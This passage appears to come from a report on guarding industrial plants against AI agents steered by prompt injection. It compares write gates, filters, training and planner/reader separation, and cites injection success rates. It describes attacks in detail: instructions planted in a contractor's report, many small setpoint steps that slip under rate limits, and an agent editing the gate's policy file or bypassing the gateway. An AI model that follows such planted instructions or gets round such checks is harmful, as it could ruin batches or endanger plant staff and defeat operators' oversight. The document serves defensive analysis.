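An interlock is a rule that blocks or forces an action while a stated condition holds. To apply one, otgate reads the emergency-shutdown tag from the live process before each write. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) explains why a gate needs that reading. In its example, the command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when the machine's light curtain, a safety sensor made of light beams, is clear, and unacceptable when something has broken the beam. The command's text is the same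 in both cases, so a judge that sees only the text must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. Guessing at random doesn't help, because it also gets one of the two right on average.

The researchers built 15 such pairs and tested four open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. A model earned a point only if it got both halves of a pair right. No model scored more than 1 out of 15 from the text alone, and adding the machine's rules did not raise any score. When the researchers also added the machine's state, the best model scored 13 and the worst still scored 0. A plain program that applied the rules to the same readings scored 15, which was inevitable because the researchers had used those rules to define the right answers. Still, the models made mistakes with the same rules and readings, which is a good reason to leave interlocks to ordinary code.

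At the reactor, the planted write of 80 °C would pass the first three checks but fail the cumulative check, because 80 is 30 °C above the value an hour earlier. It should also fail the rate check, but that depends on how the gate measures a rate. If the gate divided the change by the time since the last write, a jump from 50 to 80 °C after a quiet hour would count as only 0.5 °C a minute and would pass. A separate limit on the size of a single step would catch the jump. *APEXA* (2026) describes agents that operate equipment at a synchrotron (a large X-ray source), with a check of this kind on any motor move longer than half the motor's travel. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an industrial air-drying plant whose gate combines a step limit with hourly and cumulative limits and a waiting time.

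### Many small steps

Suppose the attacker knows about the rate limit and uses the text in the contractor's report to instruct the agent to raise the setpoint by 2.5 °C every 30 seconds. Each write complies with the limit of 5 °C a minute. If the gate had no cumulative limit, the agent could start at 6:10 and reach 80 °C with its twelfth write, five and a half minutes later.

The cumulative limit stops these increases much earlier. The first four writes take the setpoint from 50 to 52.5, 55, 57.5 and 60 °C. The fifth would raise it to 62.5 °C, which is 12.5 °C above the value an hour earlier, and otgate rejects it.

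*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls the underlying problem a "cumulative sum violation". Its example is three purchases that each comply with a spending rule but together exceed the daily limit. A gate has to keep a running total to detect this, and many don't. In a test described in *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), an agent sent 500 requests that were each valid on their own. A checker without memory approved all 500, while a version that also checked the agent's earlier requests let only 2 run. Since MCP has no sessions, the gate must store this history itself.

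The gate must also keep a single write history for each tag, covering all agents. Otherwise two agents could each change the reactor temperature by 10 °C. otgate applies each tag's rate limits to the combined writes of all agents.

Even so, a patient attacker could get past the 60 °C stop. The sample policy compares each new value with the setpoint one hour earlier, and that reference moves. If the agent always goes as high as the gate allows, the limits develop like this:

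| Time | Setpoint one hour earlier | Highest setpoint the gate allows |
|---|---|---|
| 6:12 | 50 °C | 60 °C |
| 7:12 | 60 °C | 70 °C |
| 8:12 | 70 °C | 80 °C |

The agent therefore reaches 80 °C about two hours after its first step, and the limits allow every write along the way. The cumulative limit slows the rise enough to give an operator two hours to react instead of a minute, but if nobody is watching, it only slightly delays the loss of the batch.

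A longer window would slow the climb further, but a better remedy is to measure the change from a fixed point, such as the approved recipe. If the gate allowed 10 °C either side of the recipe's 50 °C, the agent could never raise the setpoint above 60 °C. The gate would need a new reference whenever the plant switched products.

These limits also slow down honest agents. When the plant changes over to its second product, which it makes at 80 °C, an agent under the sample policy needs two hours to raise a setpoint that an operator could raise in seconds. It probably makes sense for the operator to make the changeover and the agent to make small corrections afterward.

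### When the gate cannot check

If otgate can't complete a check, for example because a network failure stops it from reading the shutdown tag, it refuses the write. Engineers call this failing closed. If the connection to the plant is down, the agent gets an error and the log records that the write did not run. If otgate crashes, the agent loses its access and the PLC keeps using the last setpoint it received.

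Refusing a write leaves the last setpoint in place, so it is safe only if that setpoint is safe to keep. Suppose an agent must hold a reactor at 60 °C for ten minutes and then return it to 50 °C. If the gate fails after the first write and blocks the second, the reactor stays at 60 °C until someone notices. Engineers should therefore permit only values the reactor can safely hold indefinitely, or leave jobs like this to the PLC's own program.

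otgate's documentation admits to some gaps. By default, the gateway keeps its record of recent changes in memory, so a restart erases the record and the first write afterward escapes the rate check. An engineer can fix this by naming a file for the record. The rate check also compares each write with the last one that otgate allowed. It can therefore miss a change that an operator has just made from her own screen. The gate in *Narrow and Deep* handles that case by checking whether a person has written to the plant recently.

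otgate's checks add about 0.16 milliseconds to a call, which doesn't matter for an agent that changes a setpoint every few minutes. Plants can also run it in a "shadow mode" that records the writes it would have allowed without sending them. From a few weeks of these records, engineers could learn how often their limits would have blocked legitimate work and what the agent would have done if its writes had been sent.

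### No other route to the controller

These limits work only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway. According to the documentation reproduced by Glama, "the policy means nothing" if the agent can reach the OPC UA server directly. The plant has to configure the server to accept connections only from the gateway, and the firewall to let the agent reach only its own channel on the gateway.

An agent could bypass the gate by using credentials in its instructions, an open Modbus port or permission to edit tomorrow's recipe. It could also bypass the gate by changing the PLC's program from an engineering workstation.

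An agent could also get around the limits by changing the rules. otgate stores its policy in a text file and takes its settings from the computer it runs on, so an agent that can edit files on that computer could raise the limit from 80 to 200 °C and restart the gateway. The gateway should therefore run on a machine where the agent has no account, and only the engineers responsible for the process should be able to change the policy.

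Plants can meet this condition with the network zones and accounts they already use. In the earlier example, the firewall let the agent's tool server write to the SCADA server. With a gate, only the gate would have that permission. Existing access controls can enforce this single route well because they don't need to interpret the messages. The gate can then examine the values being written.

### Two lighter designs

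Many tools for connecting agents to plants have far fewer checks than otgate. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP adapters for ten industrial protocols and tests three of them: Modbus, OPC UA and MQTT, a messaging protocol common in sensor networks. An engineer can switch off writing for a whole server. The Modbus adapter also rejects any number outside 0 to 65,535, the range a Modbus register can hold.

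That second check protects the register but not the process. If the reactor's register stored temperature in tenths of a degree, the adapter would accept a setpoint of 6,553.5 °C. The adapters also have no approval step and no log of writes that would reveal tampering, and they do not distinguish between users. Xavier and colleagues list these gaps and recommend filling them before production use. In 870 test runs on simulated devices, the adapters mostly behaved as designed, including in all 210 runs with deliberate faults. The tests used fixed sequences of tool calls and no language model, so they provide evidence about the software's reliability but little about misuse.

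*Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) puts more of the checking into the protocol, which is designed for small, cheap devices such as lamps and door locks. Each device comes with a manifest, a file that lists its functions and gives every parameter a type, a unit and a permitted range. A program called the Bridge sits between the model and the device and rejects any call that does not fit the manifest. The session also carries a token that names the functions the model may use. Some functions offer a dry run, in which the device returns a predicted result without acting.

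Yang tested the Bridge on tool calls from five language models, all from Chinese companies. The models controlled a lamp with functions to set the brightness, set a text label, and reboot. Yang gave them 60 adversarial prompts, three times each, and collected 675 tool calls. The token did not permit rebooting. Prompts designed to exceed the model's permissions produced 138 reboot calls that plain MCP would have let through, and the Bridge rejected all of them.

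The Bridge rejected 125 of the 160 calls (78 percent) that followed prompt injections. In 153 of those calls, the model had copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label, and the Bridge caught 118 of these by checking the label's length and characters. It also stopped the other 7 calls, which were attempts to reboot. Yang had added the two label checks after an earlier run showed that the Bridge was missing calls with copied text, so a new kind of attack might get through more often.

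The Bridge's range checks rejected only 11 percent of the calls that followed prompts asking for out-of-range values. When told to set the brightness to 200, the models mostly sent 100, the highest value allowed. That correction is helpful for a lamp, but a model told to set the reactor to 200 °C might send 80 °C, which would pass the range check and ruin the batch.

Units pose the same difficulty. Yang gives the example of a model asked to raise the temperature to 72, which sends 72 to a device that expects Celsius. If the person meant Fahrenheit, the right value was about 22 °C. The reactor's range of 40 to 80 °C would allow 72. The manifest's unit should make the error less likely, since it appears in the tool description given to the model, but the Bridge can't detect the error once the model has made it.

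| | otgate | IndustriConnect | Device Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may write | Listed tags | A switch turns a server's writes on or off | Functions named in its token |
| Value range | Set for each tag | For Modbus, whatever fits in a register | Set for each parameter, with its unit |
| Rate and cumulative limits | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Interlocks on live readings | Yes | No | No |
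| Tested on | Simulated reactor | Simulated devices | Calls from five language models to a lamp |

Of the three, only otgate would stop the small steps at the reactor. Yang acknowledges that the tokens don't limit how often the model may use a function or with what values, and leaves this question open.

### Trying the write on a model of the plant

A fixed range works for the reactor because 60 °C has much the same effect every day. Other commands can be safe or dangerous depending on the state of the rest of the system. Suppose two identical power lines run side by side, each carrying 60 megawatts (MW), and each can safely carry 100 MW. If an agent disconnects one, the other has to carry all 120 MW and overloads. At night, when each line carries 40 MW, the same command leaves the second line carrying 80 MW, which is within its limit.

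TwinGridShield, the gate that Rafy designed for electricity grids, tests each command on a computer model of the grid before releasing it. The agent can propose four kinds of action: change a generator's output, disconnect a line, cut some customers' supply, or do nothing. The release rule is:

release action *a* in state *x* only if *a* is a valid command and *f*(*x*, *a*) is in *S*

Here *x* is the current state of the grid, *f* is the model that predicts the state after the action, and *S* is the set of states that the engineers consider safe. In a safe state, the grid is connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and power cuts to customers stay within a set limit. If the predicted state fails any of these conditions, the gate blocks the action, reports which condition it would have violated, and refers the decision to an operator or a separately certified controller.

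The prediction uses a standard simplification called DC power flow, in which the power on a line equals a constant for that line multiplied by the difference in voltage angle between its two ends. The equations are linear, so a computer can solve them quickly. Rafy's gate took a median of 0.18 milliseconds. The simplification leaves out voltage limits and anything that happens while the grid settles into its new state.

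Rafy proves that the gate never releases a command that would take the grid out of *S* if every command passes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the model predicts the relevant quantities exactly. The proof is short because its conclusion nearly restates the rule, and its value is in listing these assumptions. The first two repeat the condition that the agent has no other route, and the third is new.

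The test used the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines and transformers. The standard grid has no suitable line limits, so Rafy invented them, setting most at 35 percent above the line's normal load. In the 500 simulated attack trials, the random generator standing in for a language model produced 421 dangerous commands.

A format check released all 421 commands, since every one was well formed. A text filter for signs of injection released 210. It caught role-play attempts and open instructions to override the rules, but missed disguised instructions and those hidden in a procedure the agent had looked up. TwinGridShield released none of the 421.

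The zero is weak evidence because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which commands were dangerous and to run the gate, so the two sets of decisions were almost certain to match. According to the paper, the result confirms that the program applies its own rule correctly. The comparison with the text filter is more informative. The gate examines only a command's effect, so it doesn't have to recognize each new way of phrasing an attack, as a filter does.

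Rafy then ran a more useful test by deliberately introducing errors into the gate's model. When the real demand at each point differed from the gate's figure by up to 20 percent, the gate accepted 5.63 percent of the dangerous commands. When the real line limits were 20 percent lower than the gate's figures, it accepted 30.09 percent. Even a 5 percent overstatement of the limits led it to accept 10.24 percent.

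Errors in demand do less damage than overstated line limits because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out. If the gate's model lists a line's limit as 100 MW but the line can carry only 80, the gate will accept any command that puts 90 MW on it. A utility could protect itself by entering 80 MW for every line it believes can carry 100. This would block some harmless commands, but the gate blocked none in these tests, so there may be room for more caution.

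### Simulation with real language models

Most plants don't have a process model accurate enough to check writes. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested how much such a model would help. The study simulated a chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column, and had language models respond to faults such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. It did not include attacks on the language models. The plant had 11 automatic protective functions that the agent could not override. Without an agent's intervention, the plant shut down in 18 of the 20 fault scenarios.

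They compared five ways of checking the agent's proposals. The simplest checked only that each setpoint had the right format and was within its permitted range. Another used a second call to the same language model to review the proposal. A third simulated the next 30 minutes. The fourth applied fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure, inspired by *ADMITBench* (2026), which assesses whether an action is admissible given what the agent knows, what it may do and the state of the plant. The fifth combined those rules with a simulation. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a shutdown.

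| Check on each proposal | GPT-5 nano, deciding every few minutes | GPT-5 nano, deciding only at new events | Llama 3.2 3B, deciding only at new events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Second model's opinion | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Fixed rules did best or tied for best in these three columns. With another model, Qwen3 8B, they led to one more shutdown than a range check alone. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two could be due to chance. The fixed-rule setup also required the agent to write a structured justification, which may have helped the smallest model as much as the rules did.

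One scenario shows why a range check is not enough. A drum of liquid was leaking, and GPT-5 nano lowered the setpoint for the drum's level to a value within the permitted range. The controller drained the drum faster to reach the lower level, and the plant shut down after about 23 minutes, when it would have lasted 46 with no agent. When the gate simulated each proposal first, it selected a different response that kept the plant running until the leak ended.

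In another scenario, the agent made a series of changes to the feed and the reactor's pressure. Each change was allowed, but together they upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the plant shut down about four hours into the run, after the original fault had cleared. Limits on individual tags can't prevent this, because the harm comes from the combination of changes.

These simulations had two advantages that a real plant would lack. The gate used an exact copy of the plant, and Rafy's results suggest that modest errors in such a copy matter. The researchers also paused the plant while the agent and the gate worked. With GPT-5 nano, each decision that used simulation took about two minutes, during which a real reactor would have kept changing. For slow changes, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) suggests continuing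 to compare the plant with the prediction after the write to detect when they begin to diverge.

### A permitted value on the wrong day

The main objection to a write gate is that a write can comply with every rule and still be wrong. The reactor is allowed to run at 80 °C because some batches need it. If today's batch needs 50 °C and the agent slowly raises the temperature to 80 °C, the gate will allow every write and the batch will be ruined. A simulation might not catch the error either, because it would correctly predict that the reactor can run at 80 °C without damage.

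Designers of similar gates for laboratories claim only limited protection. In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, dos Reis and Dravid (2026) built a gate that rejects impossible microscope settings, such as tilting the specimen stage by 95 degrees. They call the result "bounded execution" rather than safety. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) likewise guarantees only that an agent running trapped-ion experiments cannot damage the hardware, not that the experiments make sense.

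The argument from Taukoor and colleagues applies here too. A gate that receives only the tag, the value and the general range gets the same input whichever product the plant is making, so its decision has to be wrong for one of them. More sophisticated rules can't help unless the gate has more information.

The gate can get that information by reading the approved recipe for the current batch. It can then allow 45 to 55 °C today and 75 to 85 °C on days when the plant makes the other product, perhaps with 80 as the ceiling. With these limits, the gate rejects the planted write at once and also stops the slow climb, but still lets the agent make the correction to 53.5 °C that improves the yield. As with monitoring, the recipe must come from a system that neither the agent nor an outside contractor can change. Otherwise, one falsified note could change both the agent's request and the gate's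 limit.

This takes engineering time, because someone has to set a range for every product and keep it current. When a range is out of date, the gate blocks legitimate work, and the staff will be tempted to widen the limits to stop the complaints. Keeping ranges current is probably manageable for a bottling line with four products, but it would be much harder for a plant that makes hundreds of specialty chemicals or often tries new recipes.

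An attacker can also do some harm inside a narrow band. The agent could hold every batch at 55 °C when 50 would be better, or move the setpoint up and down all day and wear out the steam valve. otgate can limit the number of writes in a given period, which deals with the valve wear but not the poor setpoint. The plant has to decide whether it can tolerate batches made at 55 °C, and narrow the band if it can't.

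The gate can send requests to write values outside the band to an operator for approval. The band, rather than the agent, determines which requests reach the operator. Because these requests are few, the operator has time to look up the recipe before deciding, but may still approve a bad one.

Defenders of gates can also accept the objection and argue that it concerns money more than safety. If the worst permitted write spoils a batch, and an independent trip protects people from anything worse, the plant can weigh the cost of an occasional lost batch against the value of the agent's work. This reply holds only if no permitted write, or combination of writes, can hurt anyone. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant suggests that engineers should check combinations of values as well as individual ones.

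No gate can catch a write that the agent should have made but didn't. If the process depends on the agent to lower the temperature when the cooling water gets warm, an attacker only has to persuade the agent to do nothing. That temperature control belongs in the PLC's own program, which contains no language model and takes no documents as input.

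## The case for making the agent itself resistant

An agent that ignored instructions planted in the text it reads would avoid two failures that a write gate can't stop: writing a wrong value within the gate's limits, and never making a write that is needed. Supporters of this approach also argue that the agent is the right part to fix, because only the agent does something that nobody at the plant wanted. When planted text in a contractor's report leads the agent to set the reactor to 80 °C, the network, the account and the PLC all work as designed.

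Developers can train models to ignore instructions found in data, add filters that scan for injected text, or redesign the agent so that untrusted text never reaches the part that chooses actions. These measures do little to prevent the agent's own mistakes, such as leaving out a minus sign.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

In this kind of training, a developer gives the model many tasks in which a document or tool result contains an instruction that didn't come from the user. The developer rewards the model for finishing the user's task and withholds the reward if the model follows that instruction. Over many rounds, the model becomes less likely to follow such instructions.

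People soon run out of attacks to write by hand, so OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained it through self-play and rewarded it for finding attacks. In August 2026 OpenAI updated the system card for GPT-5.6, its report on tests of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded far more often, in 3.77 percent of attempts against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna (Terra and Luna are other versions of GPT-5.6). Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because the agent has to use a document's content while ignoring any instructions hidden in it.

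OpenAI describes its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than Sol. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules, so the gain may not carry over to attacks that reach the model through text in documents.

A plant usually has to take whatever resistance its vendor provides. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers typically can't retrain commercial models because the developers don't release the weights. A plant with an open-weight model could do its own training, but would have to repeat it for each new model.

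Training of this kind also teaches a model to ignore orders but not to doubt figures, so it may do little against falsified facts. In the tests by Watson and colleagues, even the Claude model often accepted falsified facts.

### Filters that look for injected text

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks text before the agent acts on it and flags likely injections. A plant can add one without changing the agent's model.

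Industrial documents are full of legitimate instructions, so a strict filter also stops useful work. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defenses on AgentDojo, a test in which agents do simulated banking, travel and office tasks. Without a defense, the most effective style of attack succeeded 45.1 percent of the time. A ready-made filter cut this to 3.6 percent, but it ended the task whenever it raised an alarm. With no attacker present, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 85 percent without the filter to 40 percent with it.

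Attackers can also disguise their text. Kashyap and colleagues cite research in which altered wording got past commercial filters, in some cases every time, while the target model still understood the text and complied. A filter has to recognize everything the larger model behind it can understand, which a small, fast program is unlikely to do.

An imperfect filter can still remove a large share of attacks. Anthropic's probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it, and the company publishes results with the probes on and off.

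### Injection rates in late 2026

For its September 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios with 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting.

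| Model | First attacker, no probes | First attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 2.05 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70 | 2.42 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68 | 0.39 | 90.93 | 18.21 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 19.47 | 15.76 |

Opus 5's injection rate rose from 2.68 percent in the first column to 90.93 percent in the third, although the model was the same. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the model, so a plant that chose Opus 5 for its first-column score could have been badly misled. The stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios against every model, even with the probes on.

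Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, which is fair because real attackers can't practice on the exact system they will attack, and each failed attempt might expose them. But they can rehearse against the same public model and, as veganmosfet did, against an open-source SCADA server.

The figures for Fable 5.1 need another correction, because Anthropic's software passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8, and all the successful coding attacks came through that model. Fable 5.1 itself answered 3,195 requests across the two tests, and no attack succeeded on any of them. These may have been the milder attacks, since the software had already diverted those that looked most like hacking. A plant's ordinary traffic about firewalls, credentials and controller code might also be diverted, so the plant should test the whole service it is buying, including Opus 4.8.

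Results were much better outside coding. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07 percent) across 14 scenarios. In a browser test with 110 scenarios and 10 attempts at each, attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model succeeded 2.64 percent of the time without safeguards. None succeeded with the full set of safeguards, which combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card of Fable 5.1's successor.

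Outside tests are scarcer. On a general injection benchmark from Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 percent against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a separate company, but Anthropic published the figures. In a November 2026 study, Kashyap and colleagues gave agents real command lines and added their own defense, Argus, which watches what an agent's programs do in the operating system. Argus stopped between 61.1 and 100 percent of the attacks, depending on which of four models ran the agent.

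Comparing developers is hard because they test different things. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services, while Anthropic reported results for several kinds of use. None of these rates comes from testing an agent with a SCADA write tool.

### How a small rate grows

An attacker who fails with one document can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

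1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The last column below corresponds to one poisoned report a day for a year.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 365 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 84.0% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% | 99.9% |

Measured attack success rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that older model: 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100. The formula gives 38 percent after ten and 99 percent after 100. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6, another older model, operated a computer through its screen, the success rate rose from 17.8 percent on the first attempt to 78.6 percent by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1 percent.

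Attack attempts are probably not independent, because some combinations of task and tools can be compromised quickly while others resist almost indefinitely. Shade's first version succeeded in 9.26 percent of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but it never succeeded in 9 of the 40 scenarios, even after 200 attempts at each. A plant can't tell from a published average which kind of setup it has, so it needs to test its own agent with its own tools on a simulated process.

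Detection also lowers the attacker's overall chance of success. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of alerting someone who then blocks the attacker. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is at most 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or about 17 percent, however many documents they send. An agent that ignores a planted instruction without reporting it lets the attacker try again undetected, so agents should report suspicious text as well as resist it.

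### Keeping the document away from the planner

Processors can mark areas of memory as data, so that nothing stored there can run as a program. A language model takes in a single stream of text and has no equivalent way to mark parts of it as data, but a designer can divide the agent into parts and control what each part receives.

CaMeL is a well-known design of this kind. Kashyap and colleagues describe it as replacing the usual tool-calling loop with an interpreter that runs a structured plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules at every tool call. A simplified version could work at the reactor as follows. The engineer asks the agent to check the contractor's report for faults in the steam jacket and, if there are none, to set the reactor to the temperature in the approved recipe.

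1. **Planning.** The planner is a language model that receives the engineer's request and the list of tools, but no documents. It writes a fixed plan: fetch the recipe, fetch the report, ask the reader whether the report mentions a jacket fault, and write the recipe's temperature to the setpoint only if the answer is "no".
2. **Reading.** The reader is a second model, with no tools. It receives the report and the question, and the surrounding program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as an answer.
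3. **Tracking.** An ordinary program runs the plan and labels every value with its source. The 50 °C carries the label "recipe system", and the reader's "no" carries the label "contractor's report".
4. **Checking.** Before the write, the program applies a rule that a setpoint may come only from the recipe system or the engineer. The 50 °C passes.

The report may still contain a hidden instruction to write 80 °C, and the reader may even try to follow it. But the reader has no write tool, and none of its three permitted answers can include a temperature. The attacker can still make it give a wrong answer. A false "yes" would delay the batch, and a false "no" would start it with a cracked jacket.

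This protection doesn't depend on how well either model resists injection, which is a major advantage over training and filters, but it makes the agent less flexible. If the report describes a sticking valve that the plan didn't anticipate, the planner can't respond because it doesn't see the report's words. Plants would also have to rebuild the software around existing agents. Kashyap and colleagues note that CaMeL needs a person's confirmation to proceed, whereas some other defenses let the agent find another way to finish the task.

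Lighter designs keep the ordinary agent and compare its actions with a clean plan. In *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026), a separate planner lists the expected tool calls from the user's request alone. PlanGuard blocks any call to a tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, a second model judges whether the difference is harmless, as when the agent writes "lastweek" instead of "last_week".

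Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on 1,054 attacks, using DeepSeek-V3.2 instructed to obey any commands it found in tool results. PlanGuard cut the attack success rate from 72.8 percent to zero. Exact matching alone also reached zero, but it wrongly blocked 27 to 38 percent of legitimate actions. Adding the second model lowered that to between 1 and 3.3 percent. The test set uses separate tools for users' tasks and attackers' goals, so the result is mainly evidence that PlanGuard can block unexpected tools. It is weaker evidence that PlanGuard can block an expected tool called with a bad value, as in the reactor case.

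Ying and colleagues' proposed defense, AgentVisor, also uses a checker that has no access to the raw document. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If a call fails, the agent receives an explanation and may try once more. Attack success fell to 0.65 percent, and the share of work completed fell by an average of 1.45 percentage points. The second try is not checked. That may be acceptable for a calendar entry, but at the reactor the retry should go through the same checks as the first call.

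### When the setpoint must come from the document

Now suppose the engineer asks the agent to set the reactor to whatever temperature the contractor's report recommends for the first batch after a repair. The contractor recommended 55 °C, but an attacker has changed the figure in the report to 80 °C.

The planner, which hasn't seen the report, makes a sensible plan to get the recommended temperature from the reader and write it to the setpoint. For this plan to work, the reader must be able to return a number, and it returns 80. The write is wrong even though every part of the design works, the write tool is the one in the plan, and the engineer did ask for the contractor's value.

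When a value is labeled "contractor's report", the program can refuse it, accept it, or ask the engineer. Refusing it would also block a legitimate 55 °C and leave the job undone, while accepting it would let the attack succeed. If the program asks, the engineer has to judge a number she had wanted to avoid looking up. The label helps her because it shows that the 80 came from outside the plant. A write gate with a range for today's batch could also catch the 80 without her.

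Having a second model judge the value doesn't solve this. PlanGuard's second model would receive the engineer's request, the expected calls, the actual call and the agent's stated reasoning. The request contains no temperature to compare with 80, and the reasoning comes from an agent that has read the altered report. AgentVisor's checker would also have no number from the engineer to compare with 80.

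Separation still limits the attacker to changing one number in one write, when they could otherwise use every tool the agent has. The plant can reduce the risk further by having its engineers check outside recommendations and copy them into the recipe system, so that agents never take setpoints directly from a contractor's document.

### Written warnings against checks at execution

Many agents have none of these defenses and rely on a warning in their instructions. NetInjectBench, a July 2026 benchmark by Shayoni and colleagues, compares such warnings with checks made when the agent acts. It covers computer networks, not industrial plants, and its agent handles problems such as packet loss, blocked traffic and failed logins.

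Besides the 80 attack scenarios, the benchmark has 40 ordinary tasks and 10 configuration changes that management really has approved. The approved changes penalize a defense that stays safe by refusing everything. All the tools are mock-ups. The table gives the percentage of attacks that ended in an unsafe action, averaged over Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Defense | Open orders to break policy | False claims of authority | All attacks |
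|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 13.5 | 37.8 | 25.6 |
| Rules repeated after the untrusted text | 10.8 | 32.5 | 21.7 |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 8.3 | 28.3 | 18.3 |
| Second call to the same model, without the text | 5.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Block on all configuration changes | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Check against the approval record | 0 | 0 | 0 |

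Written warnings take almost no effort to add, and they helped a great deal. They were least effective against false claims of authority, and their effect depended heavily on the model. With markers around the text, Llama's unsafe actions fell from 58.8 to 1.3 percent, while Qwen's fell only from 96.3 to 48.8 percent. A plant that changed models could therefore lose most of its protection even if the prompt stayed the same.

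Blocking all configuration changes also blocked all 30 attempts to make approved changes. It did not stop 12 attacks in which the agent revealed the network's layout instead of changing anything.

The check against the approval record is a fixed program. It allows a configuration change only if a separate system records an active approval, an open maintenance window and a change request number, and if the tool, device and exact change all match that record. Otherwise it substitutes a harmless action, such as fetching logs. It allowed every approved change. When Shayoni and colleagues altered the records in 90 further tests, for example by naming the wrong device, it blocked all 90 changes.

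The zero follows largely from the setup, since the attackers couldn't edit approval records and none of their requests matched one. With 240 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval extends to 1.58 percent. The comparison is still informative because the check worked equally well with Qwen, which obeyed almost every attack, and with Llama, which resisted many. Stronger models would presumably have narrowed the gap, but the study didn't include any.

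At the reactor, a write gate that reads the approved recipe would serve the same purpose, but it would allow a range of values instead of one exact change approved in advance.

### Can anyone prevent injection completely?

David C argues in a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a model has no internal boundary between data and instructions. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

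The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The security vendor Penligent summarizes OpenAI's March 2026 guidance as designing systems to limit the damage from a successful manipulation, instead of trying to identify every malicious input.

Supporters of this approach reply that the remaining rate of successful attacks can become low enough to accept, and they have some evidence. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7 percent of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5 percent against Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5 percent. In July, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In September, a new set of attacks from Anthropic succeeded against Opus 5 in 7 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none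 with them.

That is fast progress, and it may be enough for an agent that books travel. It doesn't refute David C, whose claim is about guarantees. Opus 5's results against Shade's two versions show how quickly a low rate can rise when someone trains a better attacker.

Designs that separate planning from reading come closer to a guarantee because they enforce a boundary the model itself lacks, between instructions and data. They resemble the parameterized queries that protect databases, and have the same limit. A parameterized query prevents text in a price field from running as a command, but it will still store a false price. Similarly, a divided agent can prevent a contractor's report from choosing which tool to call, but if the plan takes the setpoint from that report, the separation doesn't check whether 80 °C is right.

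## Whether a wrong write leads to physical harm

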